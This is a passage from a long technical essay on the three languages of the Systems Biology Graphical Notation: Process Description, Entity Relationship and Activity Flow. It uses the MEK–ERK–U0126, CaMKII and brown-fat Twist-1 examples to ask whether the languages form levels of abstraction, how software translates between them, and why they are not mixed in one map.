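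Movement is also awkward to show in ER. The language has no compartments, so an author gives the entity a location variable and changes the variable's value. The CaMKII map shows glutamate receptors entering the synapse this way. In 2009, SBGN's designers listed creation, destruction and movement as things that ER does not easily represent.

The order of events is a greater loss. A reader can follow ERK from one pool to the next in PD, whereas ER keeps ERK in one place, surrounded by rules about all its sites. According to SBGN Bricks, a set of reusable diagram patterns, ER's main limitation is that it cannot show sequences of events. This is slightly too strong, since a necessary stimulation can show that the tyrosine must be phosphorylated before the threonine. ER also has a delay operator for an influence that takes time to act. But a reader has to work out a longer sequence by linking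 one rule to the next, and the map gives no order for two events that no rule connects. Tiger and colleagues found that ER diagrams work well for simple circuits but make the order of events hard to trace in complex ones.

### Computing with rules

In rule-based modelling, modellers write reaction rules instead of listing every state, and software computes with those rules. One rule for ERK might be that MEK adds a phosphate to an unphosphorylated tyrosine at a certain rate, whatever the state of the threonine. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* (Hucka, Nickerson and colleagues, 2015) recommends ER for drawing such models.

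The program rxncon, which Tiger and colleagues developed, is especially close to ER. Its users make one list of what can happen and another of when it can happen. For yeast, for instance, the first list includes the fact that the kinase Hog1 can phosphorylate the protein Hot1. The second includes the condition that Hog1 can do this only when it has phosphates on both a threonine and a tyrosine. According to *Network reconstruction and validation of the Snf1/AMPK pathway in baker's yeast*, ER makes the same distinction, with statements corresponding to the first list and influences to the second. Rxncon can use the two lists to produce both an ER diagram and a model that a computer can run.

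The model needs a rate for each reaction, but a stimulation in an ER map shows only that the rate increases, not by how much. For every state that speeds up or slows down a reaction, rxncon splits the reaction into two rules with separate rates, one for when the state is true and one for when it is false. A reaction with *k* such influences can therefore need 2^*k* rules. Necessary stimulations and absolute inhibitions are simpler, because the rate is zero in one of the two cases. Some of the combinatorial explosion therefore returns in the model, but only for sites that affect the same reaction.

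Tiger and colleagues tested their method on the yeast MAP kinase network, with 84 components and 222 basic reactions. They first tried to list every possible state with BioNetGen, a program that expands rules into a full reaction network. The first three rounds produced 207, then 1,524, then 372,097 states, and the team stopped there. They then ran the model with NFsim, which tracks individual molecules and applies the rules as it goes, so it never needs the full list. The test showed that a computer can run a network this size from its rules, but because the team used placeholder rates, it didn't show that the model behaves like yeast.

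Researchers have since used the same approach for CaMKII. *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* describes a simulation of how CaMKII molecules phosphorylate each other, in which the software applies each rule only when it needs it. This takes less time and memory, which makes the calculation feasible on current high-performance computers. This protein would have been hard to model with the 2012 version of rxncon, which could not distinguish two identical molecules in a complex and so could not specify that one must phosphorylate the other. ER can specify this with the label "trans".

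Rules are easier for a computer to run than for a person to follow as a sequence of events. Vasilescu, Schaff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visualizing mechanistic models by integrating site-specific molecular details into reaction networks* that the product of one rule rarely matches the starting point of the next exactly, because each rule includes different sites. If an author draws each rule as a reaction and tries to link them, the diagram is often disconnected.

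They solve this by merging all the forms of a complex that contain the same molecules into one node. Six rules for EGFR then become a connected diagram with six processes and four complexes, where readers can follow the receptor as it binds its growth factor, pairs up and gains phosphates. However, the diagram no longer shows which sites each step depends on, so readers have to click on a process to find out.

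## What does an Activity Flow map show, and what does it leave out?

An Activity Flow (AF) map shows which activities in a cell increase or decrease which others, but leaves out the chemistry behind these effects. For example, it can show that MEK activates ERK without showing how. Mi, Schreiber and colleagues (2015) set out Level 1 Version 1.2 of the language in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation: Activity Flow language*.

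### Activities and influences

A node on an AF map represents something that molecules do, such as binding a hormone or phosphorylating other proteins, rather than the molecules themselves. For example, the receptor EGFR binds a growth factor outside the cell and works as a kinase inside it. An author can draw these activities as two nodes, "EGFR binding" and "EGFR kinase", or as a single node for the receptor's overall activity. One node can also represent the joint activity of a complex. Mi and colleagues leave the choice to the author, so two correct maps of the same pathway can have different numbers of nodes.

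In an Activity Flow map, every biological activity is a plain rectangle. A small shape on its border, called a unit of information, can give the type and name of the molecule the activity comes from. If two rectangles carry the label "EGFR", readers know that both activities belong to the same protein. Another shape marks an outside influence, such as a pulse of light or a lack of glucose. Each activity appears only once in each compartment.

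Four kinds of arc connect the activities, with no process nodes in between:

| Arc | End of the line | Effect on the target activity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Empty arrowhead | Raises it above its basal level |
| Negative influence | Bar | Lowers it below its basal level |
| Unknown influence | Empty diamond | Changes it in a way that is poorly understood or complicated |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then empty arrowhead | Makes it possible at all |

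An influence can be direct or pass through steps the author left out. As in PD, a node can have only one necessary stimulation, so an author who needs two must combine them with a logical operator.

AND means all the inputs are needed to influence the target, and OR means any one of them is enough. A delay, drawn as a circle containing the Greek letter tau, means the influence takes time to appear. NOT is less clear, because Mi and colleagues define it to mean that the input cannot influence the target, whereas in ordinary logic it would mean that the absence of the input has an effect.

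A phenotype, drawn as a long hexagon, can receive arcs but not send them, as in PD. This is a problem when an outcome affects something earlier in the pathway. A draft of the language included a "process" node that could both receive and send influences, but a 2011 survey didn't settle the matter and the editors eventually dropped it. An author can get around the restriction by drawing the outcome as an activity, as the editors did with gene transcription in one of their sample maps.

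### MEK, ERK and U0126 as an AF map

The AF map of the running example has three nodes, for the activities of U0126, MEK and ERK. A negative influence runs from U0126 to MEK and a positive influence from MEK to ERK. Readers can see at once that the drug reduces ERK activity, which they would have to work out from a PD map.

This map looks almost the same as the informal diagram that SBGN was meant to improve on, but its arrow has a narrower meaning. The arrow means only that more MEK activity leads to more ERK activity. It can't mean that MEK turns into ERK or moves ERK to another part of the cell.

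Whoever draws the map still has to decide how strong a claim to make. A positive influence arc from MEK to ERK suggests that ERK has some activity even without MEK. If nothing else in the cell can phosphorylate ERK, a necessary stimulation arc would be more accurate, because ERK can't work as an enzyme without its phosphates.

The map stays the same size however many phosphorylation sites the proteins have. ERK's four forms become one node, and p53's 134 million forms could also become one. But the map doesn't show that ERK needs two phosphates, which is added first, or that phosphatases remove them. A reader couldn't tell from this map whether ERK would still work after a mutation removed its threonine.

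Leaving out the mechanism is useful when researchers are unsure of it. The drug U0126 may weaken the binding between MEK and ERK as well as block phosphorylation, so anyone drawing a detailed Process Description map would have to decide which steps it affects. The negative influence shown on the Activity Flow map is correct either way.

### One arrow, many mechanisms

Very different events inside a cell can produce the same positive influence. For example, in *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways*, Touré, Le Novère and colleagues (2018) contrast the statement that the enzyme PI3K activates the kinase AKT with the chemistry behind it. In *Transcriptional Activity of PGC-1α and NT-PGC-1α Is Differentially Regulated by Twist-1*, Jun, Gettys and Chang (2012) describe several ways in which cells increase the activity of PGC-1α, a protein that helps to switch on genes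 for burning energy, and of a shorter version, NT-PGC-1α.

| Positive influence | What happens |
|---|---|
| MEK on ERK | MEK adds phosphates to ERK |
| CDC25A on CDK1 | CDC25A removes a phosphate that inhibits CDK1 |
| Calmodulin on CaMKII | Calmodulin binds to CaMKII and makes it less likely to fold |
| PI3K on AKT | PI3K converts one lipid into another, which binds to AKT |
| Ras on RAF | Ras helps RAF move to the cell membrane, where other kinases phosphorylate it |
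| Cold on PGC-1α | The cell transcribes the PGC-1α gene more often and makes more of the protein |
| p38 MAPK on PGC-1α | A phosphate protects PGC-1α from being broken down |
| PKA on NT-PGC-1α | A phosphate keeps NT-PGC-1α in the nucleus, where it acts on genes |

An AF map would use the same arrow for all eight, although they behave differently. A phosphatase can reverse MEK's effect on ERK, for instance, but extra PGC-1α lasts until the cell breaks it down. Making new protein also takes longer than adding a phosphate to an existing one. An author can add a delay to the slower influence, but the map doesn't show how long the delay is.

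A reader couldn't infer the direction of an effect from its mechanism either. For example, phosphorylating ERK activates it, but the kinase WEE1 inhibits CDK1 by phosphorylating one of its tyrosines.

In *Translation of SBGN maps*, Vogt, Czauderna and Schreiber (2013) recommend rules for converting Process Description maps to Activity Flow that turn different kinds of arc into the same kind. Stimulation and catalysis both become a positive influence on the product of a process. Even an inhibition can become a positive influence, because blocking a process preserves the molecules it would have used up.

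### A feedback loop in brown fat

The specification's main example is about brown fat, a tissue that burns energy to produce heat. Mi and colleagues adapted the example from a figure in *Twist-1 is a PPARdelta-inducible, negative-feedback regulator of PGC-1alpha* by Pan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2009). PPARδ is a receptor in the cell's nucleus that controls genes, and Twist-1 is a protein that restrains PGC-1α.

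The map starts with a signal from nutrients or metabolism, which has a positive influence on PPARδ. PPARδ stimulates the expression of the Twist-1 gene. Twist-1 has two nodes, one for the gene's activity and one for the protein's. The protein has a negative influence on PGC-1α, and PGC-1α has a positive influence on PPARδ. PGC-1α also promotes the activity of other, unnamed transcription factors (proteins that control genes). An OR operator shows that either PPARδ or these other factors can stimulate the genes for burning energy.

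A reader can find the feedback loop by starting at PPARδ and following the arcs. More PPARδ activity leads to more Twist-1, which leads to less PGC-1α activity, which leads to less PPARδ activity. The loop therefore opposes both rises and falls in PPARδ activity. Any loop with an odd number of negative influences works this way.

A PD map would need many more nodes to show the same loop. According to *A tale with a Twist* (Dobrian, 2012), Twist-1 binds to PGC-1α at the genes PGC-1α controls and recruits the enzyme HDAC5, which inhibits those genes. The AF map shows all of this as a single line with a bar at the end.

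That line can mislead readers of the AF map, who would expect Twist-1 to reduce everything that PGC-1α does. Jun and colleagues gave mouse brown fat cells that lacked PGC-1α either the full-length protein or NT-PGC-1α, which is missing the part that Twist-1 binds to. They then raised Twist-1 levels 12- to 16-fold. In cells with the full-length protein, Twist-1 suppressed the activation of three genes involved in burning fat and producing heat, but did not affect several other genes that PGC-1α controls. In cells with NT-PGC-1α, Twist-1 suppressed none of the genes tested. These levels of Twist-1 were artificially high, so the effect in an animal may be weaker.

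An author could fix some of this within AF by drawing PGC-1α and NT-PGC-1α as separate activities and connecting Twist-1 only to the first. They could also split the node for energy-burning genes in two, one for the genes Twist-1 affects and one for the rest. The map would be more accurate, but it would be larger and the loop would be a little harder to see.

The example also has an arc that seems too strong. Mi and colleagues write that PPARδ "positively influences" the expression of the Twist-1 gene, but they draw a necessary stimulation. Read strictly, that arc means a cell can't express Twist-1 without PPARδ activity. But Dobrian reports that PPARδ doesn't affect the basal level of Twist-1 expression, and increases expression when a molecule activates the receptor. An ordinary positive influence would fit that better. AF is vague about mechanisms, but its arcs still have definite meanings,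 and an author can choose the wrong one.

### Whether an AF map can stand alone

SBGN's designers expected many biologists to find AF familiar, since most published diagrams of signalling pathways already worked much the same way. *SIGNOR 2.0, the SIGnaling Network Open Resource 2.0* lists SIGNOR, SignaLink and KEGG's signalling pathways as also using activity flows, while Reactome stores reactions. AF also suits experiments in which researchers disable a gene or change a cell's surroundings and measure what happens, because they can draw the result without knowing all the steps in between.

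AF can show some details that the other languages leave out. A sodium channel has a gating activity, which responds to the voltage across the cell membrane, and a conductance activity, which lets sodium through. Mi and colleagues draw these as separate nodes and point out that each depends on a few amino acids in a particular three-dimensional arrangement, which PD and ER can't illustrate. The advantage is fairly small, because PD and ER can both show that the channel opens and lets sodium in, as Touré and colleagues do in their maps of it. AF lets the author name what each part of the channel does, but it doesn't show the arrangement of the amino acids either.

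Despite these benefits, the designers advised in 2009 that an AF diagram "should not exist alone", because its influences are so ambiguous. They wanted authors to use AF only for viewing and to pair it with detailed PD and ER maps when possible. Mi and colleagues also recommend PD or ER maps for the details if the mechanism is known, but they let authors put the details in a note instead.

The program that Vogt and colleagues extended shows a PD map and its AF version side by side. Selecting a node or arc in one highlights the corresponding parts of the other, so a reader can use the PD map to look up what an arrow in the AF map means.

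Another option is to attach the mechanism to each influence. *SIGNOR 4.0* (Lo Surdo, Iannuccelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a database with 40,940 such relationships between 13,768 entities. Its nodes are mostly molecules, so it isn't strictly AF, but each relationship has a direction, an effect and a mechanism, such as phosphorylation or binding. For 76% of phosphorylations and 49% of dephosphorylations, it also gives the amino acid involved. One view makes the phosphate a separate node. It shows WEE1 increasing phosphorylation at tyrosine 15, which then inhibits CDK1, instead of a single negative influence from WEE1 to CDK1. This adds the most important detail without a full PD map, though it still doesn't show CDK1's other sites or how they combine.

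The 2009 advice is impossible to follow when nobody knows the mechanism. Suppose researchers disable gene A and find that protein B becomes less active. They have good evidence that A promotes B's activity, but A might act on B directly, through ten other proteins, or by changing how much B the cell makes. To draw this in PD, they would have to choose the forms of B before and after the change. PD has symbols for omitted and uncertain processes, but these also need inputs and outputs. In ER, the researchers could give B a variable called "state" and have A stimulate the value "active", but the result would contain no more information than the AF map. The brown fat example has the same problem, since nobody can draw the chemistry of transcription factors that haven't been identified.

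In these cases the AF map is the most detailed one that the evidence supports. But most pathways include both well-understood and poorly understood influences, and AF uses the same arrow for both. The diamond-ended arc doesn't help, because it means that the effect is unclear, not that the mechanism is. Unless the map has notes, a reader can't tell whether an arrow leaves out a known reaction or stands for an unknown mechanism.

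## Are the three languages levels of abstraction?

People who work with SBGN describe the relationship between its languages in two ways. In 2009 the designers called PD, ER and AF "orthogonal" and described them as alternative projections of the underlying biology. A projection is a partial view, like the floor plan or front elevation of a house, each with measurements the other lacks. SBGN's *Specifications*, the web page that introduces the languages, still uses both terms. But in 2013 Vogt and colleagues wrote that the languages correspond to "three levels of abstraction of the same biological knowledge", which would mean that they show the same thing in different amounts of detail.

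Researchers who describe the languages as levels don't agree on the order. Rougny and colleagues place PD at the reaction level, AF at a "more abstract" activity level and ER at a "conceptual influence level", which seems to put ER furthest from the chemistry. Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ*, call PD the most detailed language and mention mechanistic details for ER but not for AF, which would put ER in the middle. Balci and colleagues place the languages at "varying levels of detail" in their abstract but call PD one of three views in their introduction.

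If the three languages are levels of abstraction, a biologist with a detailed PD map could produce the other two kinds of map by removing detail, and could check existing maps against it. But if they are projections, the PD map may lack facts that an ER map needs.

### The languages side by side

SBGN's designers compared the languages in 2009 on these points, among others:

| | PD | ER | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
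| What gets its own node | Each state of a molecule | Each molecule, once | Each activity |
| Biochemical meaning | Unambiguous | Unambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Detail | Mechanism of processes | Mechanism of relationships | Influences, without mechanism |
| Time order | Order of events | None | Order of influences |
| Hard to show | Molecules with many states | Creation, destruction and movement | Binding, separation and molecules with many states |
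| Best suited to | Metabolism and other stepwise mechanisms | Signalling by molecules with many states | Effects of genes, and signalling with simple activities |

In the table, no order with PD at the bottom gives levels of abstraction, where each language shows only part of what the one below it shows. If ER is in the middle, AF at the top shows time order, which ER omits. If AF is in the middle, ER at the top shows the mechanism, which AF omits.

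The case against putting ER in the middle is the weaker of the two, because ER can show some order. It can show, for example, that ERK's tyrosine must gain a phosphate before its threonine does. But a more detailed map doesn't necessarily have more nodes. The receptor EGFR may have two nodes on an AF map and only one on an ER map that shows far more of its chemistry.

### A test for abstraction

The table suggests that the three languages don't form a single series from most detailed to most abstract, but one could still be a simpler version of another. To test this, we can call map B more abstract than map A if someone can get B from A by leaving things out but can't recover A from B.

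Leaving things out includes merging nodes, since one node for all the forms of ERK omits the differences between them. It also includes removing a step and joining the ends, so that "A makes B, and B makes C" becomes "A leads to C". Whoever simplifies the map may choose what to drop, but may not add a fact missing from the original, such as which form of a protein is active.

### Turning a PD map into an AF map

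Vogt and colleagues' program translates PD into AF in three steps, so it offers a direct way to apply the test. The first step converts the nodes. Each entity pool becomes an activity, and the pool's shape becomes a small mark on the border that gives the type of molecule. The program drops state variables and the mark for a multimer, which is a group of identical units bound together. It also drops the empty set, because AF represents activities rather than matter.

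The user then has to choose how the program handles certain pools. If two pools have the same name but different states, like ERK with and without its phosphates, the program can merge them or keep both and add the state to the label. It can merge the copies of a cloned pool, number them or delete them. Deleting them makes sense for ATP, which often adds nothing to the flow of information. Numbering the copies breaks the rules of AF until someone changes the labels by hand.

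Next come the arcs. The program removes each process node and connects the nodes around it directly. An enzyme that acted on a process can now influence what the process makes, what it uses up, or both. Vogt and colleagues recommend these translations:

| Arc in PD | Influence on what the process uses up | Influence on what it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stimulation | Unknown or negative | Positive |
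| Catalysis | Unknown or negative | Positive |
| Inhibition | Unknown or positive | Negative |
| Necessary stimulation | Unknown or negative | Necessary stimulation |

They add that catalysis could sometimes become a necessary stimulation, since most reactions don't normally proceed without their enzyme.

Finally, the program repairs anything that breaks the rules of AF. A logical operator may have only one outgoing arc, for example, so the program copies any operator that ends up with several. It also removes an AND or OR that has only one input left.

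This translation can't be reversed, because a PD map in which ERK has one phosphorylation site and another in which it has two can both become the same AF map. The other half of the test is whether the AF map contains only what was already in the PD map, which is easier to judge with a small example.

### Two reactions, several maps

Glycolysis is a series of reactions in which cells break down glucose for energy. In the first reaction, the enzyme hexokinase moves a phosphate from ATP to glucose, producing glucose-6-phosphate (G6P) and ADP. In the second, an isomerase (an enzyme that rearranges a molecule's atoms) turns G6P into fructose-6-phosphate (F6P). The second reaction is reversible, but the first effectively runs in only one direction. If ATP and ADP are left out, a PD map of the two reactions has five pools and two processes.

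Users of the program want different things from an AF map, so Vogt and colleagues decided against a single automatic translation and wrote four templates. The "enzyme activities" template shows how enzymes influence the other molecules, or metabolites. For a one-way reaction, it draws a positive influence from the enzyme to the product and an unknown influence to the starting material. For a reversible reaction, it treats both sides as products. The "metabolite activities" template ignores the enzymes and shows only what turns into what. The two templates give these arcs:

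| From | To | Enzyme activities | Metabolite activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexokinase | Glucose | Unknown influence | No arc |
| Hexokinase | G6P | Positive influence | No arc |
| Isomerase | G6P | Positive influence | No arc |
| Isomerase | F6P | Positive influence | No arc |
| Glucose | G6P | No arc | Arc |
| G6P | F6P | No arc | Arc |
| F6P | G6P | No arc | Arc |

The two maps share three nodes and no arcs, so neither could be derived from the other, although both come from the same PD map. They are more like a road map and a river map made from the same survey than like maps of a country at different scales, where there is roughly one way to zoom out.

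A third template, "simple enzyme activities", leaves out the metabolites and links hexokinase to the isomerase, because the isomerase uses what hexokinase makes. The fourth, "combined activities", keeps nearly everything and replaces each process with an AND operator, so that glucose, ATP and hexokinase together influence G6P. The result is about as complicated as the PD map, but a reader can't tell that the reaction uses up the glucose and not the enzyme, because both are just inputs to the AND.

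The program can link several AF versions to one PD map at once. Vogt and colleagues intended the linked view partly as a check on the translation, so that users can change the rules if they notice that something important is missing.

### What a list of reactions implies

The enzyme template shows an unknown influence from hexokinase to glucose, even though hexokinase helps to use glucose up. In 2008, François Fages and Sylvain Soliman, computer scientists at the French research institute Inria, proved a theorem about how far a set of reactions determines which molecules influence which others. Fages gives the definitions and the proof in *Computational Methods in Systems and Synthetic Biology*.

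Start with a list of reactions, each with a formula for its rate. The amount of molecule B changes at a speed that depends on all the reactions that make it or use it up:

*dB/dt* = the sum, over all reactions, of (number of B made − number of B used) × rate

A has a positive influence on B if adding a little A would increase *dB/dt* for at least some amounts of the molecules, and a negative influence if it would decrease *dB/dt* for at least some amounts. The sign of the influence is the sign of the partial derivative ∂(*dB/dt*)/∂*A* at those amounts. Calculating this derivative requires the rate formulas, which a PD map doesn't contain.

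There is also a shortcut that ignores the rates. A has a positive influence on B if some reaction requires A and makes more B than it uses, and a negative influence if some reaction requires A and uses more B than it makes. An enzyme counts as required but not used up. For example, if C catalyses the conversion of A into B, the shortcut gives A and C a positive influence on B and a negative influence on A.

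Fages and Soliman proved that the shortcut gives exactly the same influences as the full calculation under two conditions:

1. More of a molecule that a reaction needs never slows the reaction down, and speeds it up in at least some circumstances. No other molecule affects the rate.
2. The shortcut never gives one molecule both a positive and a negative influence on the same target.

The most common rate formulas in biochemistry meet the first condition. If only the second fails, the shortcut still finds every real influence but may add false ones. An inhibitor violates the first condition because it slows a reaction, so Fages and Soliman extended the theorem by listing inhibitors separately and reversing their signs.

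This is good evidence that AF is more abstract than PD. When the conditions hold, the reactions alone determine the directions of the influences, whatever the rate constants are. The calculation is also fast. Fages describes a reaction model of Kohn's map of the mammalian cell cycle, with 500 variables and 800 reaction rules. The calculation took 0.2 seconds to find 1,231 positive and 1,089 negative influences, and no pair of molecules had both.

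The second condition is still necessary. Fages gives the example of a molecule A that breaks down at the rate *k*1 × *A* and promotes its own production at the rate *k*2 × *A*. The net effect is (*k*2 − *k*1) × *A*, which is positive or negative depending on which constant is larger, so a map without numbers cannot show its sign.

Applied to glycolysis, the shortcut gives hexokinase a negative influence on glucose. Vogt and colleagues' table includes this option, but their template doesn't use it. The template gives the isomerase a positive influence, which is right only some of the time. The enzyme speeds up the reaction in both directions, so it both makes and uses up G6P. Extra isomerase lowers G6P when there is a lot of it relative to F6P, and raises it when there is little. AF also allows an unknown influence for complicated effects, which would be more accurate here.

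### Finding an inhibition that nobody drew

A reader of the PD map of MEK, ERK and U0126 has to work out that the drug is an inhibitor. Fages and Soliman's shortcut can do this mechanically. Binding uses up free MEK, so U0126 has a negative influence on MEK. MEK has a positive influence on ERK with two phosphates, because MEK catalyses the reactions that make it. The three-node AF map of the drug, MEK and ERK therefore follows from the PD map.

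MEK both makes and uses up the forms of ERK with one phosphate, so this map as a whole doesn't meet the second condition. The result still holds, because a lemma in the proof applies to each pair of molecules separately. If the shortcut gives only one sign for the influence of one molecule on another, that influence is real.

The same shortcut gives MEK a negative influence on U0126, since binding also uses up the free drug. Whenever two molecules react, each has a negative influence on the other. This is correct, but hardly anyone would want it on an AF map, because glucose and ATP would appear to inhibit each other.

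These mutual inhibitions also complicate analysis. The biologist René Thomas proposed that a system can have more than one steady state only if its influences include a positive loop, meaning a loop with an even number of negative influences. Two molecules that inhibit each other form such a loop, so a single binding reaction satisfies the condition, which then can't rule out multiple steady states. Baudier, Fages and Soliman (2018), in *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels*, addressed this by labelling each influence with the reaction it came from, so that they could ignore loops that used the same reaction twice, along with two other kinds of uninformative loop. They showed that 160 of 506 published models can't have multiple steady states, and the analysis took less than 0.05 seconds per model.

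An AF map has no such labels, so someone who translated these models into AF and threw away the originals could no longer run the analysis, even if every arrow was correct.

Detail can also be lost before the translation starts. Informal drawings of the MAPK cascade show a signal that only travels forward, but models of the cascade can oscillate, which requires negative feedback. When Fages derived the influences from a reaction model that includes each enzyme-target complex, the feedback appeared. It arises because a target ties up the kinase above it while the two are bound. If an author replaces these complexes with catalysis arcs, as PD allows, the PD map already lacks the feedback, and no translation to AF can recover it.

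### From maps to Boolean models

Two other programs make simplified maps for particular jobs. One of them, SBGN Bricks' *PD2AF Converter*, builds on Vogt and colleagues' rules and aims to produce AF maps like those people draw by hand. It replaces certain patterns of "hidden" inhibition, including inhibition by complex formation, with a negative influence.

To simplify a map this way, the converter has to determine which forms of a protein are active. It treats a form as inactive if it doesn't regulate anything on the map. When a protein gains a phosphate, the converter can merge the two forms into one activity if the first is inactive and the second is active. But it also accepts a second form with no outgoing arcs, because the author may not have drawn them. That may well be a sensible guess, but under the test it counts as adding information.

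Aghamiri and colleagues' program, CaSQ, goes a step further and produces a Boolean model, in which each molecule is either on or off and a logical rule determines when it switches. CaSQ reads maps from CellDesigner, a drawing program whose diagrams are similar to PD maps, and converts them in four steps:

1. It merges or deletes nodes that add little. For example, it deletes an inactive form of a protein that does nothing except turn into the active form, and merges two proteins into their complex if neither does anything else.
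2. It draws a positive influence from everything a reaction needs to everything the reaction makes, and a negative influence from each inhibitor to the products.
3. It writes the logical rules. A reaction is on if all its starting materials are on, all its inhibitors are off and at least one of its catalysts is on. A molecule is on if any reaction that makes it is on.
4. It makes the names more specific and, if the user wishes, removes parts that aren't connected to the rest.

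CaSQ's documentation describes the result as close to an AF map, though not a strict translation into one. On five published maps of 125 to 1,361 nodes, CaSQ removed 14% to 45% of the nodes.

Aghamiri and colleagues designed CaSQ to ignore the mutual inhibition between molecules that react. It also doesn't look for hidden inhibition, because they didn't want to delete the products of reactions, which can be meaningful outputs even when inactive. These choices are reasonable, but they miss U0126's inhibition of MEK. Under CaSQ's rules, the drug's only influence is a positive one on the MEK–U0126 complex. Switching the drug on would leave MEK on and ERK phosphorylated, so a modeller would have to add the inhibition by hand.

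The logical rules depart further from the map. Aghamiri and colleagues mostly combine activators with OR because authors rarely know whether a target needs several of them at once. A PD map usually doesn't contain that information, so CaSQ's rules add an assumption. The Boolean model is therefore not purely an abstraction of the map, though it is simpler in most respects.

Aghamiri and colleagues checked the models against two that other researchers had built by hand. For a map of the MAPK network, they used six known biological results in the comparison. The CaSQ model matched three and partly matched two, although in two of the three matches it lacked one of the nodes used in the original test. In the sixth result, ERK stays on when RAS or RAF is always active, but in the CaSQ model ERK was off. This is a serious error because activating ERK is the MAPK cascade's main function, but the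 comparison doesn't show whether the fault lies in the map or in the assumed logic.

The other comparison was for mast cells, a type of immune cell. The two models had 30 nodes in common, and on those nodes the hand-built model had nine stable states. CaSQ's model reproduced three of them exactly, four with one node different and two with two nodes different. But it also had tens of thousands of other stable states, largely because it kept separate many inputs that the human modellers had grouped. The modellers knew which differences they could ignore, but the map CaSQ worked from didn't include that information.

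### Comparing PD and ER

The test gives a different result for PD and ER. Turning a PD map of two proteins with three phosphorylation sites each into an ER map requires knowing whether a phosphate on a certain site makes binding more likely. The PD map shows that binding happens in all 64 combinations of states, but not how readily. The same goes for a receptor that becomes more active once a hormone has bound to it.

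Going from ER to PD looks more promising, at least for ERK. A program can work through the rules for ERK's two sites and list its four forms, which are the pools in the PD map. ER can also show creation, destruction and movement, though awkwardly. These points alone might make ER the more informative language, but the two languages differ in other ways too.

But PD can show that two modifications are on the same molecule, which ER generally can't. In a PD pool of doubly phosphorylated ERK, every molecule has both phosphates. An ER map can require a phosphate on the tyrosine and a phosphate on the threonine before ERK acts on another protein. Under a strict reading, two ERK molecules with one phosphate each could satisfy this, because ER has no general way to specify that several rules apply to the same molecule. Most readers would guess that the author meant one molecule with both phosphates,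 but the map doesn't specify this.

Each language, then, is a reduced version of a more detailed description, not of the other language. That description could be a full model listing every state of every molecule and the rate of every reaction. A modeller could use it to work out both which forms exist and which phosphates make binding more likely. This is close to what the designers meant by projections. "Orthogonal" is less apt if it suggests that the languages have nothing in common, since a PD map and an ER map can both show that MEK phosphorylates ERK.

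The designers expected that software could often generate AF maps from ER as well as from PD. The ERK example supports this. Suppose the ER map includes the rule that ERK needs both phosphates to act on its target. Leaving out the sites gives a positive influence from MEK to ERK, and leaving out the binding gives a negative influence from U0126 to MEK. This may be easier than starting from PD, because the ER map already shows that the drug inhibits MEK. Vogt and colleagues' program handles only PD, and they hoped others would work on the remaining pairs.

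The three languages therefore form at most two levels of abstraction. Once someone has chosen what the map is for, AF is more abstract than PD and probably more abstract than ER, while PD and ER are alternatives at the detailed level. This ordering applies only to AF maps that correspond to a more detailed map, so it excludes those that record an effect whose mechanism nobody knows. Authors can also name activities in AF, such as a channel's gating and conductance, that have no separate nodes in PD.

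Someone who has a good PD map can make an AF map mostly by deciding what to leave out, but to make an ER map they have to go back to the experiments to find out which sites affect which interactions.

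## Why are the three languages not mixed in one map?

A biologist may know the chemistry of one part of a pathway but only the overall effect of another, so it would be convenient to draw the first part in PD and the second in AF on the same map. SBGN's designers considered merging the languages in 2009 but decided against it. They thought a single type of diagram would bring back the unmanageable numbers of interactions that they had designed the separate languages to avoid. They also thought the formal descriptions behind the languages were so different that a merged diagram could no longer be interpreted reliably. They were mainly thinking of diagrams on paper, so their reasons don't rule out software that links separate maps.

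### Would a merged map be too large?

In the earlier example of two proteins that bind each other and have three phosphorylation sites each, the PD map has 80 pools and 280 processes, while the ER map has two entities, six assignments and one interaction. Putting both on one page would add only nine items to the PD map, so nearly all of the combined map's size would come from PD.

ER loses its main advantage when an author connects it to PD, because its rules then have to refer to PD's processes. Suppose a phosphate on one site helps the proteins bind. An ER map shows this with one arc, because it has only one binding interaction. The PD map has 64 association processes, and the phosphate is present in 32 of them, so the rule would have to refer to all 32.

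But a mixed map doesn't have to show everything. MEK, ERK and U0126 would fit on one page in all three languages at once, and replacing part of a PD map with AF arrows makes it smaller. The size argument therefore rules out only a complete merged map of a complicated system. Any good objection to a small or selective mixture has to be about meaning.

### Shared symbols with different meanings

The languages share some symbols because the designers hoped this would make them easier to learn. As a result, a reader of a mixed map can't always tell which language's rules apply to a symbol.

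| Symbol | PD | ER | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arrowhead | Speeds up a process | Makes a relationship stronger or more likely | Raises an activity |
| Rounded rectangle | A pool of one macromolecule in one state | An entity of any kind, in all its states | A small label for an activity that comes from a macromolecule |
| Filled black dot | Molecules binding into a complex | The cases in which a statement is true | Not used |
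| Long hexagon | An outcome, treated as a process | An outcome, treated as a statement | An outcome, treated as an activity |

All three specifications link the arc with the empty arrowhead to the same entry, "stimulation", in the Systems Biology Ontology, a shared vocabulary for models in biology. A program can't determine from this entry alone whether the arc affects a process, a relationship or an activity.

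PD and ER also differ in whether the amount of the stimulating molecule matters. In PD, as Balci and colleagues explain, the arc's effect depends on how much of the molecule there is. In ER, the arc takes effect if at least one suitable molecule exists. If the arc is read literally, adding more MEK speeds up the phosphorylation of ERK in PD but makes no difference in ER once some MEK is present.

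Two nodes can even look identical and mean different things. In PD, a rounded rectangle labelled "CaMKII" with "P@T286" on its border represents a pool in which every molecule has a phosphate on threonine 286. But in the CaMKII map by Sorokin and colleagues, "P@T286" on the same node names a variable that can be true or false, so the node includes molecules with and without the phosphate.

The languages also differ in what a reader should assume when a map omits something. ER treats all interactions and assignments as reversible, so a map that shows ERK gaining a phosphate implies that ERK can lose it again. A PD process runs in one direction unless the author draws it as reversible, and the separation of a complex always needs its own process. If a mixed map has no phosphatase, a reader can't tell whether ERK keeps its phosphates.

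### A mixed map of MEK and ERK

Suppose an author draws two PD pools of ERK, one without phosphates and one with both, and a process that leads from the first to the second. The author then borrows from AF and draws an arrow from MEK to the pool with both phosphates instead of to the process. A line ending in a bar runs from U0126 to MEK.

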